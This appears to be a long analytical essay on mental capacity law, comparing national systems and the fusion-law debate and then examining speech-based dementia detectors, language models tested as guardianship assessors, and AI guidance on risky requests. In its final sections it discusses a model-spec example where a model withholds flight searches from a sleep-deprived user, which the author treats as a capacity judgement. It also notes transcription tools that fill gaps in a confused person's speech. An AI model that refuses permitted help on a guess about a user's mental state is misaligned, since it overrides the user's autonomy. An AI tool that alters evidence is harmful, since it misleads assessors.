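Conscientious assessors also disagree. In four of the 27 London reviews, practitioners struggled to reach a "confident or agreed decision" about someone's capacity. More training in the Act would not have settled the Maudsley raters' dispute about inconsistent patients, because the Act does not specify how much inconsistency is too much.

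The Bristol study makes a different criticism, that a test of particular decisions is a poor fit for self-neglect. People rarely decide to stop washing or to fill their kitchens with rubbish. They repeatedly put off washing and cleaning until they are living in squalor. The study recommends that policymakers consider how well the decision-specific approach suits such cases, and whether the Act should deal more explicitly with executive function. The first suggestion is stronger, because Newstead and colleagues found only thin evidence bearing on the second.

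On this evidence, most of the recorded failures are due to poor practice, though the vagueness of "use or weigh" explains many of the disagreements among people who do apply the test. Improving practice should come first, partly because it would show how serious the vagueness is. Until staff routinely assess the four abilities and record their reasons, nobody can tell how often two careful assessors would disagree about the same person.

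## How do other legal systems decide who has capacity?

Several countries have adopted functional tests much like the Act's. They differ more on whether a person must have an impairment to be found to lack capacity, and on what other people may do after such a finding. The table compares England and Wales with eight other systems. India's statute covers only mental healthcare.

| System | Is a diagnosis or impairment required? | Functional test | Are unwise choices expressly protected? | What follows a finding of incapacity |
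|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Yes | Understand, retain, use or weigh, communicate | Yes | Others decide in the person's best interests |
| Ireland | No | The same four abilities | Yes | Joint decisions or a representative, guided by the person's will and preferences |
| Northern Ireland | Yes | The same four, and appreciate the information's relevance | Yes | Best interests, with special regard to the person's wishes |
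| Scotland | Yes, a mental disorder, or a physical disability that prevents communication | Act, or make, communicate, understand or remember decisions | No | Any intervention must benefit the adult and take account of their wishes |
| India | Not for the test, but mental illness is required for admission | Understand, appreciate consequences, or communicate | Yes | A nominated representative supports the patient and may temporarily consent |
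| Singapore | Yes | The same four as in England | Yes | Best interests |
| Victoria, Australia | Not for the test, but a disability is required for guardianship | The same four as in England | Yes | A guardian follows the person's will and preferences unless this would cause serious harm |
| California | A deficit in mental function, but a diagnosis alone is not enough | Understand and appreciate consequences, and communicate | Partly, since isolated careless spending cannot prove inability to manage money | A court can appoint a conservator |
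| New York | No | Understand and appreciate one's own inability to manage | No | A court can appoint a guardian with only the powers needed |

Removing diagnosis from the capacity test often has a limited effect. In Victoria and India, diagnosis still matters when someone wants to appoint a guardian or admit a patient to hospital.

Small differences in wording can affect who is found to lack capacity. Under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000, a person can be incapable of "acting" as well as of deciding. Neil Marsh explains his rent perfectly and then spends the money in the pub. To establish that he lacks capacity, an English social worker has to show that he cannot use the information about his rent. A Scottish social worker could perhaps argue more directly that he is incapable of acting on his decision, but that description could also apply to most people who break their resolutions.

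India's Mental Healthcare Act 2017 lists three abilities and joins them with "or". Read literally, this means a patient needs only one of them, so almost everyone who can speak would have capacity. Parliament probably did not intend that. Singapore's legislators copied most of the English test. In *Re BKR* (2015), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that judges may consider undue influence when it works together with an impairment, but that influence alone does not make someone lack capacity under the statute. The English court had left this question open in JW's case.

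New York's guardianship test is closer to the outcome approach that the Law Commission rejected. A judge asks whether the person is likely to come to harm because they cannot look after themselves or their property and do not adequately understand that they cannot. This test suits self-neglect better than the Act does, because the judge does not have to identify a specific decision, such as a decision to stop washing. But it also makes expected harm part of the definition of incapacity. New York and California compensate by requiring clear and convincing evidence before a court appoints a guardian or conservator, which is a higher standard of proof than English courts apply.

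### Ireland: will and preferences

Until 2023, Irish courts could make an adult a ward of court under an 1871 statute. The law treated wards as lacking capacity for everything, including instructing a solicitor. The Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 replaced this system, and the judgment in *Child and Family Agency v General Solicitor for Minors* describes the change as the most fundamental in this area for almost 150 years. The courts had three years from April 2023 to review every adult ward. Shortly before the deadline, the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reported that a significant number of reviews would be late and that another Act would deal with the unfinished cases.

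Ireland's 2015 Act uses the same four abilities as the English Act but requires no impairment, so the cause of an inability does not matter. If JW could not weigh information about her husband, an Irish court could find that she lacked capacity even if her husband was the only reason. This brings some coerced adults within the statute, but it also exposes people with no disability to a finding of incapacity. And if a man already makes a woman's decisions, appointing someone else to make them is an odd way to free her.

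Irish law offers help at three levels. A decision-making assistant gathers and explains information and leaves the choice to the person. A co-decision-maker makes decisions jointly with them. If that would not be enough, a court can appoint a decision-making representative. Anyone who intervenes must give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's past and present will and preferences. In England, a decision-maker must consider the person's wishes but may conclude that following them is not in the person's best interests.

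The level of support a person receives can depend on who is available to provide it. Decisis' *Gentleman with intellectual disability discharged from wardship appointed decision making representative* summarises the case of a man who, on the medical evidence, lacked capacity to make welfare, health and money decisions without a co-decision-maker's assistance. Nobody suitable could act as co-decision-maker, so the High Court appointed a representative, who had to decide jointly with him as far as possible. The court also ordered a review of his capacity within three years. If a suitable co-decision-maker had been available, he might have kept more legal control over his life.

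Irish judges had begun to separate capacity from best interests before the 2015 Act took effect. In 2022 Ms Justice Niamh Hyland released a man in his fifties with alcohol addiction from wardship and detention in a nursing home. According to The Irish Times' *Judge lifts order for nursing home detention of man in 50s* (2022), she held that a psychiatrist who found that he lacked capacity had not followed the existing law on capacity, because the psychiatrist had focused on his best interests.

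A 2025 Irish case shows how the presumption of capacity can protect a former ward's choice to marry. A man in his forties with an intellectual disability had been with his partner for more than twenty years. The High Court had temporarily stopped him from marrying while he was a ward, so the couple exchanged vows in a symbolic ceremony. His care home later asked the Circuit Court to declare that he could not consent to marriage. PILA's *Irish Court Confirms Marriage Rights for Adults with Intellectual Disabilities* (2025) reports that the judge refused because nobody had rebutted the presumption.

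#### Ava's case

The Irish Supreme Court considered the 2015 Act in *In the Matter of CNB*. Hyland, by then a Supreme Court judge, gave the leading judgment in October 2026. The case concerned a woman born in 1996, whom Hyland called Ava. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that Ava had schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. She spent about five years in a psychiatric unit in Galway before moving to a residential centre in County Meath, far from her mother. A court made her a ward in October 2022, although her mother and half-sister objected.

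When Ava's wardship was to end, the High Court appointed a representative from an official panel, with authority over her personal welfare and property. Ava apparently wanted her father to take the role, and her half-sister had offered to make the welfare decisions. The solicitor in the case took instructions only from the official who acted for Ava as a ward, and that official wanted someone from the panel.

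Ava's half-sister appealed on two grounds, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) sets out in Hyland's words. The first was that Ava had no independent lawyer. The second was that the order was too broad, because the High Court had handed over two whole areas of Ava's life without identifying the decisions within them or considering whether different people should make different ones. The half-sister also argued that the judge had not distinguished enough between types of decision when reviewing Ava's capacity.

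The second ground matters in any legal system with a functional test, because a judge can apply the test carefully and still undo its effect with a sweeping order. A woman who cannot manage an inheritance may be able to choose her clothes, her visitors and her doctor. If the order covers "personal welfare", she loses legal control of all three, even though nobody asked whether she could make those choices. Naming every decision would be impractical, since new ones come up each week, but a court can at least treat money, medical treatment and family contact separately. Irish Legal News' *Another milestone for assisted decision-making in Ireland* reports that another Irish judge had already asked for separate representatives for welfare and for property.

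The Supreme Court found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles in appointing the representative, and sent the application back for a new hearing. Hyland rejected the argument for a separate lawyer because Ava, as a ward, could not instruct one, and the official acting for her had no interests apart from hers. But the official had to make sure, as far as possible, that someone found out Ava's will and preferences and put them before the court. The court also had to minimise its intervention in her life and consider the value of her existing family relationships. Hyland attributed the problem to a failure to carry out these duties and found no inherent defect in the system of representation. Much of the evidence about the English Act also points to poor implementation rather than an inherent defect.

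Ireland has also had problems with "use or weigh". In another High Court case, a doctor thought that a man who had resisted assessment could understand and retain information and communicate a choice, but could not weigh the information "in a meaningful evaluative way". According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, Ms Justice Egan began from the presumption of capacity and noted that no Irish case had decided what follows when someone frustrates an assessment by refusing to take part.

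### The case for a single law

Even in England, a finding of capacity does not always protect a refusal. C could refuse to have his leg amputated, but if he had refused medication for schizophrenia while in Broadmoor, doctors could have given it to him by force under the Mental Health Act 1983, whether or not he had capacity. Under that Act, doctors can detain people who have a mental disorder and pose a risk to themselves or others. Parliament reformed the Act in 2025 without making incapacity a condition of detention. Holland's *The model law of Szmukler, Dawson and Daw* describes the Act as the most significant statute outside criminal justice for challenging an adult's right to self-determination.

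Dawson and Szmukler (2006), in *Fusion of mental health and incapacity legislation*, argued that mental health law discriminates against people with mental disorders. A person with diabetes who has capacity can refuse insulin even if she will die, but a person with schizophrenia who understands and weighs her options just as well can be overruled because her illness is psychiatric. The law also treats dangerous people unequally. A man who becomes violent when drunk keeps his liberty until he breaks the criminal law, while a man with a mental disorder can be detained because of what doctors fear he will do.

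They proposed replacing both kinds of law with a "fusion law", a single statute for all involuntary treatment. Its central condition would be that the patient lacks capacity, whether because of a stroke, an infection or schizophrenia. In an emergency, reasonable grounds to believe the patient lacked capacity would be enough to start treatment, and the patient could quickly get legal help and a hearing. After an assessment lasting perhaps several weeks, a court or tribunal would decide whether treatment could continue against the patient's objections. Any extra checks for especially intrusive treatments would apply to surgery as well as psychiatric drugs.

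They reply convincingly to the objection that psychiatric capacity is too hard to assess. English doctors already have to decide whether people with schizophrenia have the capacity to refuse an amputation, and deciding whether they have the capacity to refuse electroconvulsive therapy is not obviously harder. Predicting violence is not easy either.

A fusion law might also allow earlier treatment, because doctors would not have to wait until a patient who lacked capacity became dangerous. Many families would welcome that, but removing discrimination could increase the use of force for some people while reducing it for others. Owen's figures for incapacity on three London wards do not show how many detained patients doctors would have to release, because his sample included voluntary patients.

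### Northern Ireland's unfinished experiment

Northern Ireland's legislature passed the first full fusion law, the Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016. Lynch, Taggart and Campbell (2017), in *Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016*, explain that its test requires an impairment, as in England, but also requires the person to be able to "appreciate" the relevance of the information. Mr Hale, who blamed his voices on a neighbour's transmitter, could fail on this ground alone. The added requirement may make the test more honest, but Lynch and colleagues warn that earlier reliability studies may not apply to it.

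The safeguards increase with the seriousness of the intervention. Restraining someone requires a risk of harm and a proportionate response. A serious treatment also requires a formal capacity assessment and consultation with a nominated person, whose role is usually to speak up for the patient. To detain a patient, staff must show a panel of three that the patient lacks capacity and that there is a risk of serious harm to the patient or serious physical harm to others. Because staff must show both, risk alone gives them no general power over people who have capacity.

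*Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that the Act also makes a valid advance refusal binding on doctors, whether it concerns physical or psychiatric treatment. A woman with bipolar disorder could refuse a drug while well and expect doctors to respect this during her next manic phase. However, Lynch and colleagues say staff are protected from liability if they give urgent treatment when the refusal is in doubt.

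There are two large exceptions. Children under 16 remain under the old mental health legislation, which is a problem if that legislation is discriminatory. Criminal courts can also hospitalise offenders who have capacity, even against their wishes. Doctors cannot then treat these offenders without their consent, so a hospital may have to hold patients who refuse treatment.

Ten years after the Act passed, only part of it is in operation. In 2025, Stavert and McKay reported in *Unified mental health and capacity law* that it was still not fully in force, and that the Mental Health Order of 1986 would be repealed only once it was. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference* had earlier found that the provisions on healthcare decisions were among those not yet in force. The safeguards for depriving people of their liberty do operate, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy reports that they extend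 further into community care than the English ones. But the tribunal that hears challenges to them does not publish its judgments, so outsiders can learn little from its decisions.

### Suicide, violence and relapse

The hardest case for fusion is a suicidal person who has capacity. For example, a man with moderate depression plans to kill himself after his wife's death. He understands what death is, accepts that treatment might help, and has thought about his children. In England, doctors could detain him if his disorder and the risk to his safety warranted it. Under a pure fusion law, they would have to let him leave once they were satisfied that he had capacity.

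Defenders have a reasonable answer for most such emergencies. Doctors could hold him while they assessed him, and since depression often impairs appreciation, many people in his position would turn out to lack capacity. If he had capacity, defenders could point to the woman whom MacDonald allowed to refuse dialysis after an overdose. English law already lets some people with capacity die when they could be saved, and defenders can ask why refusing psychiatric treatment should be different. But few clinicians would find it easy to let him leave, and they would probably stretch the meaning of "appreciate" until he failed the test. Lynch and colleagues similarly worry that staff will mistake a foolish choice for incapacity, and that the new law will end up restricting people more than the old one.

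Governments have worried more about public safety. *Mental health law across the UK* describes how an English expert committee chaired by Genevra Richardson accepted that the same principles should govern mental and physical healthcare wherever possible. But the committee declined to make incapacity a condition for compulsory care, because a mental disorder can occasionally have consequences for families and, very occasionally, for strangers. It proposed that doctors could detain patients with capacity only at a higher level of risk, and the government rejected even that. Scotland's mental health law does require a "significantly impaired" ability to make decisions about treatment, but Stavert and McKay point out that doctors can still force a particular treatment on a patient who has capacity to refuse it.

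Supporters of fusion reply that people with mental illness commit only a small share of serious violence, an argument made in Szmukler and Kelly's published debate, *We should replace conventional mental health law with capacity-based law* (2016). This is a good argument against singling them out, but it does not help a mother whose son has threatened her, has capacity, and has not yet done anything for which the police could hold him. It would be consistent for a legislature to create a power to detain dangerous people whether or not they were ill, but most people would rightly find that alarming.

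Relapse is a less obvious problem, because medication may restore a patient's capacity and he can then refuse to take any more. *Mental health and incapacity legislation*, a letter replying to Dawson and Szmukler, recalls a case in which services treated a man until he could make his own decisions and then left him to fend for himself. The letter also expresses doubt that capacity-based law would do much to reduce stigma. Strictly, abandoning the man was a failure of care, since a fusion law doesn't stop nurses from visiting, but compulsory powers do make services keep track of people.

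*Harnessing the power of fusion?* concludes that the reason for joining two such different bodies of law may be "irremediably flawed" and that the change could harm patients with ordinary medical conditions. For example, a confused man with pneumonia might face procedures designed for a psychiatric ward. Official reviews declined to recommend fusion for England and Wales in 2018, or immediate fusion for Scotland in 2022.

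### Doing without a capacity test

Some disability advocates think fusion leaves the main injustice in place. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a treaty, commits states to giving disabled people equal standing in law. According to Stavert and McKay, the committee that monitors it wants states to abolish laws that let somebody else decide for a person on the basis of a capacity assessment, and to offer support with decisions instead. Even if a functional test is neutral on paper, assessors mostly apply it to people whose disability has already raised a doubt, so dropping the requirement of an impairment, as Ireland did, may not change who has to take the test. In August 2026 Ireland told the committee that it would keep its formal reservation, so that others can still decide for disabled people when "necessary", according to The Irish Times' *Ireland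 will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026).

Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 went much further, recognising the full legal capacity of disabled adults and ending the court orders that had declared them incapable. A disabled adult can formally choose people to help him understand and express a decision. If he cannot express his wishes by any means, a judge can appoint supporters, who try to work out what he would want. Someone still has to judge whether he can communicate, so a small part of the capacity test survives. Peru also kept guardianship for spendthrifts and habitual drunkards, although under a rule like section 1(4) their unwise choices alone would not justify it. The main danger is that support may not be enough. If Mr Dunn kept insisting that the bank would refund him, supporters could explain again but could not stop the loan,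 and he might well choose Colin as a supporter.

Hardly anyone has measured whether people do better under any of these systems. A fair comparison would follow similar people for years and record whose wishes prevailed, how often anyone used force, and who came to harm. Northern Ireland could have provided one, but it has not brought the decisive part of its law into force. The available figures are mostly counts of procedures. Stavert and McKay cite about 332,000 applications in England in 2023–24 to deprive people of their liberty under the Act, compared with about 52,000 new detentions under the Mental Health Act. Even if the first figure falls after *AGNI*, far more people are likely to be confined because they lack capacity, often with weaker safeguards, than under mental health law. A single statute could therefore affect care home residents even more than patients on psychiatric wards.

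## Can software judge capacity from speech or text?

Each of these legal systems requires someone to talk to the person and judge their answers, a step that busy staff often skip. Researchers have been trying to automate parts of it. Some train software to detect dementia from a short recording, and others have language models read a case file and recommend an outcome.

Detecting an impairment is not the same as judging whether someone can make a particular decision. A perfect detector would flag Mr Dunn, who has Alzheimer's disease but could still decide to lend Colin the money. It might miss Neil Marsh, whose language was intact after his fall, and it would be little help with a patient who has anorexia and talks fluently about her death. Treating a detector's output as a finding of incapacity would bring back the status approach, using a score in place of a diagnosis.

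### From a picture to a prediction

Most detectors start from a set task in which the speaker describes the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing of children stealing biscuits behind a woman's back while her sink overflows. Software removes background noise and cuts the recording into segments, and a person or a speech recognition program transcribes the speech.

The researchers then turn the recording into numbers. From the sound, they measure features such as pause length, speed and loudness. From the transcript, they measure the variety of the vocabulary, the length of utterances, the coherence of the account, and how often the speaker uses a pronoun instead of a noun. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, finds which combinations of numbers go with a diagnosis. Newer systems rely less on features researchers choose by hand. A language model converts the whole transcript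 into a long list of numbers representing its wording and meaning, and the classifier learns from that list.

By 2020 many groups had built software to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, but they had tested it on different and often unbalanced data. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, set up a competition, the ADReSS Challenge, so that everyone could use the same recordings. These came from 156 people, half with Alzheimer's disease and half without, and the organisers matched the two groups for age and sex. Competitors trained their systems on 108 people and tested them on the other 48. The University of Pittsburgh had collected the recordings between 1983 and 1988, according to *Beyond surface form* (2025).

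The organisers' simple system correctly classified 62.5 per cent of the test group from sound alone and 75 per cent from manual transcripts. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The transcript version found 15 of the 24 people with Alzheimer's disease and wrongly flagged 3 of the 24 without it.

The two groups also had very different scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination. In the test group, the people with Alzheimer's disease averaged 19.5 out of 30 and the others nearly 29. Marson's patients had mild disease and would probably have been harder to classify.

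Later challenges made the task harder. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021) describes one in which competitors got recordings without transcripts. *Multilingual Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech* (2023) describes another in which they looked for features that work in more than one language.

Accuracy has risen a good deal since then. In *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the 2020 and 2021 data, with 274 people for training and 119 for testing. They used one language model to process the sound and another for an automatic transcript, then joined the two sets of numbers. They report an accuracy of 92.4 per cent, which fits 110 correct answers out of 119, and call it a new state of the art.

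### New speakers and free conversation

Everyone in Huang's data described the same picture. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, tested what happens when the setting changes. They used four collections of recordings, three in Mandarin and one in English, with 663 speakers in all. Each time, they trained a detector on three collections and tested it on the fourth.

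Of the 70 features examined, 59 were higher in impaired speakers than in healthy speakers in some collections and lower in others. For example, impaired speakers were silent for more of the recording in three collections, but for less of it in the fourth. A few features were consistent: impaired speakers used proportionally more pronouns in all four collections, for instance.

A language model that read the transcripts did better than any single feature, but its results were very uneven. Lu and colleagues scored it by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen impaired speaker as more at risk than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It averaged 0.769, but scored 0.968 on one Mandarin collection and only 0.520 on another. The second collection mixed picture descriptions with word tests and free conversation, so the model failed on the material closest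 to ordinary talk. Adding a few of the more reliable features raised the worst score to 0.615 at best.

The model was small by current standards, and Lu and colleagues did not retrain it for the task, so a larger model might transfer better. Huang and colleagues say theirs does, but they tested this only by moving it between the 2020 and 2021 challenges.

### Ordinary typed chat

None of the participants in these studies typed. Typed text has no pitch, loudness or hesitation, and a long gap between messages may only mean that the user was interrupted.

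A chat also has no set task. When everyone describes the same kitchen, leaving out the overflowing sink is informative, but here nobody knows what the user ought to have mentioned. A man who types "can i move it all to him today" may be confused about what "it" is, or may have explained it three messages earlier. Pronouns were among the few stable signs in Lu's recordings, but people use them all the time in conversation.

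A program also has no baseline for a new user, whereas Cyril's daughter knew how he used to shop. A service that stored years of a woman's conversations could compare her writing with her own earlier writing, which is more promising than comparing it with strangers' writing. But the company would be keeping a running record of her mental decline, and she might not have agreed to that.

Many healthy people write in ways that could look like impairment. Someone writing in a second language may use a small vocabulary and simple sentences, and someone with dyslexia may misspell words or leave them out. Neither affects whether the person can decide to sell a car. Drunkenness can remove capacity for a few hours, but a detector trained on Alzheimer's disease has not been trained to recognize drunkenness.

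The words may not be the user's own either. Mr Dunn's daughter might type for him, or he might ask a chatbot to tidy up his message, which would remove the errors the detector relies on. If Colin typed the request in Mr Dunn's name, the detector would assess Colin's writing. That mistake worries me more than the others because the detector would clear a request that somebody ought to question.

### Why most flags would be wrong

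Suppose someone solved all these problems and built a detector for chat with 85 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity. In other words, it flags 85 per cent of the people who are impaired and correctly passes 85 per cent of those who are not. Among 1,000 users, 20 are impaired. The detector flags 17 of them and misses 3. It also flags 15 per cent of the other 980, which is 147 people. The share of flags that are right is

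17 / (17 + 147) = 0.104

or about one in ten. The result depends heavily on how common impairment is in the group, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Impaired people per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 147 | 10% |
| 200 | 170 | 120 | 59% |
| 500, as in the ADReSS data | 425 | 75 | 85% |

A detector can therefore score well on a balanced benchmark and still be wrong about most of the ordinary users it flags. Even if it matched Huang's figure by correctly classifying 92.4 per cent of both impaired and healthy users, only about one flag in five would be right. For half its flags to be right while it still found 17 of the 20 impaired users, it could wrongly flag no more than 17 of the 980 healthy users, a specificity of about 98.3 per cent.

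These calculations concern impairment, not capacity, and some of the 17 could still make the decision in front of them, as Mr Dunn can. A flag may be good enough to prompt a closer look in a memory clinic, where many patients are impaired, but it is poor evidence about a stranger on a general chat service. Whether an AI system should act on a flag is a separate question.

### Language models as assessors

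A language model can at least attempt the harder task, since it can read about a person's circumstances and give reasons for a conclusion. Few studies seem to have tested this. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) used the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had referred to one hospital between 2018 and 2024. A board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, had already made a recommendation in each case.

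Forensic specialists turned each file into a short anonymous summary and left out the board's conclusion. The researchers gave the summaries to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, together with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code. Each model had to choose one of five outcomes:

- full guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency
- guardianship because of addiction, overspending or a harmful way of life
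- guardianship at the person's own request, because of old age, disability or serious illness
- a legal adviser for certain transactions
- no guardianship.

Gemini was the most accurate of the three models, agreeing with the board in 86.3 per cent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, the models' answers matched their earlier ones 94 to 97 per cent of the time.

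This result is respectable, but the mix of cases made it easier to achieve. The board had recommended full guardianship for 65.8 per cent of the whole group and for 102 of the 112 people with dementia, so a model could score well using little more than the diagnosis.

The models did badly in cases that called for a lighter measure. The board recommended guardianship at the person's own request for 27 people, and the models got only about 30 per cent of these cases right. They usually chose full guardianship, which would have removed more of the person's rights than the board thought necessary. ChatGPT and Claude also got most of the legal adviser cases wrong, while Gemini got 78 per cent right.

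Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnosis and disability, and too little to the abilities people still had. They also note that the summaries never mentioned whether the person had asked for guardianship, although the law makes that request essential. A human expert reading the same summaries might have done no better. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't account for facts missing from the summaries.

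The specialists had also done most of the assessing beforehand. In the study's sample case, a woman of 72 with Alzheimer's disease, the summary records that she had difficulty following the interview and that her insight and judgement were impaired, so the models did not have to question her. The models chose between kinds of guardianship, so the results do not show how well a model would judge someone's capacity to make a particular decision.

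Two specialists then reviewed 60 of the cases, first alone and later with a model's recommendation. They revised their initial answer in 13.3 per cent of the reviews they did alone and 6.7 per cent of those they did with the model. The recommendation may have helped them get the answer right the first time, or it may only have made them more confident.

A better test would repeat the Maudsley study with a model in place of one of the two interviewers. A model might manage part of the job, because the senior clinicians in that study agreed quite well from written material alone. Text can therefore preserve much of the evidence, as long as someone has asked the right questions. A model could also score answers on an instrument like the MacCAT-T and explain a treatment repeatedly without getting impatient. It would have more trouble detecting that the patient was drowsy or that her husband was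 standing behind her.

A clinician also cannot rely on a model to signal when it needs help. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with experts on how much support to give people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models averaged 41 points on a questionnaire about intellectual humility and the experts averaged 29, but the models' scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

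### AI in the assessor's paperwork

Social workers already use AI to transcribe conversations and write up assessments. On 20 November 2026 the government published guidance on this for England. The guidance is non-statutory and mainly for councils, according to the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists accountability and professional oversight among the guidance's principles, and quotes a chief social worker who welcomed the guidance for keeping practitioners' judgement central.

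This implies that a social worker assessing capacity can let software draft the record but must reach the conclusion herself. Section 5 of the Act already requires a reasonable belief, which she can hardly form by signing a draft she has not checked.

The announcement also reports a pilot in Swindon, where an AI tool cut the time for writing up a Care Act assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. That is useful, but the average assessment conversation also shortened, from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. This gives a social worker less chance to notice the kind of warning sign that, since TDB's case, makes a capacity assessment necessary. The person may be better off if she uses the time she saves for a second visit, but probably not if her manager gives her more cases instead.

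Automatic notes are especially risky in capacity assessments. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) mentions research by the law reform charity JUSTICE on tools that transcribe social workers' notes and meetings. The tools tend to fill in gaps, and the audio is not kept. Filling a gap does little harm in most meetings, but in a capacity assessment the gap may be the evidence, and completing a confused man's sentence makes him look more capable than he was.

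Contributors to the Social Care Institute for Excellence's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) raised concerns about consent, capacity and the inferences that AI tools draw. The Department of Health and Social Care's guide for care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), warns that there is little evidence that AI can write truly personalised care plans, and tells staff to review any plan that AI produces.

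Expert witnesses have also begun to get into trouble over their use of AI. Mental Capacity Law and Policy announced that the December 2026 Mental Capacity Report includes "a salutary tale of the expert and AI" in its practice and procedure part, which covers the Court of Protection. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a Family Court case from the same autumn, the court had commissioned an independent social worker to assess the parents and relatives of three children. She said that she had used Microsoft Copilot in a limited way, had kept it out of her professional analysis and had reviewed her reports. But later reports still contained Copilot's remarks on its own drafts, including a comment that one version was "more likely to withstand cross-examination".

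The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct grammar. However, he found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report, and he could not give her evidence considerable weight (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). At a conference for expert witnesses that autumn, another judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, said that the main risk was the "erosion of independent judgment" and urged experts to disclose their use of AI immediately. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, had just recommended requiring experts to declare it (Legal Futures, 2026, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*).

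An expert can declare to the court that they used AI, but the judge also needs to know what the patient said. A drafting tool could mention all four of the Act's abilities in every report, even if nobody had asked the patient about them. A recording of the patient's answers would be better evidence, if someone has kept one.

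## Should an AI assess a user's capacity before honouring a risky request?

An expert who drafts her report with Copilot still has to answer for it in court. But many people now take risky requests, meaning requests that could seriously harm them if fulfilled, straight to a chatbot. No professional sees the request, and the chatbot usually has little information about who is asking. AI companies have already given their models a good deal of guidance on such requests, although they rarely describe the issue as one of capacity.

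### What the companies want their models to do

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The aim was to let models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of the values resemble ideas in the Act. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports, which is similar to the Act's duty of support. Minimising harm includes taking account of foreseeable consequences, which are also the core of the information relevant to a decision under the Act.

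The new Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also covers choices that a user may regret. The model should point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

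This is close to the unwise-decision rule, but the angry email is an easy case because the sender can reconsider. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The passage does not cover what the model should do if the user's condition prevents them from reflecting.

An earlier version of the Spec had a harder example, in which a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland for the next day. OpenAI (2025) wanted the model to mention the lack of sleep, say that this might be an impulsive decision, and suggest resting and talking to a professional or someone the user trusts. It classed cheerfully listing flights as a violation. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice, so OpenAI probably still wants this kind of response.

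In OpenAI's example, a rested user who asked for the same flights would get them, so the model withholds help because of this user's apparent state of mind. That is very close to a judgement about capacity. Under the Act, signs of mania would be a reason to find out more, but the model does not ask what the user plans to do in Iceland or whether they can afford the trip. Searching for flights also doesn't commit the user to anything, so the model could have shown the fares and urged the user to sleep before booking.

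In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude, Anthropic says it wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also to care about their long-term wellbeing. If a legal activity would endanger only the user, Claude should weigh the two and generally err on the side of autonomy. Since Claude usually cannot check who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group.

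An AI can avoid assessing individual users by choosing one response for everyone who might make the same request. This works well for a question about the dangers of fasting, where one careful answer can suit nearly everyone who asks. It is less useful once a user has said something that sets him apart, such as that his bank will refund any money he loses.

These documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Other developers have published less. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) compared OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at the end of 2025. It found a self-harm policy on every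 company's website except xAI's, but none of the four companies identified who was accountable for irresponsible behaviour.

### How models respond to distress, youth and danger

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). ChatGPT directs such users to helplines and professional care, avoids agreeing with delusions, and suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also transfers some sensitive conversations to safer models.

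OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. But OpenAI defined what counted as satisfactory and did the measuring itself, and the figures are for a model from 2025. Clinicians who rated individual responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the model often had no single professional view to learn.

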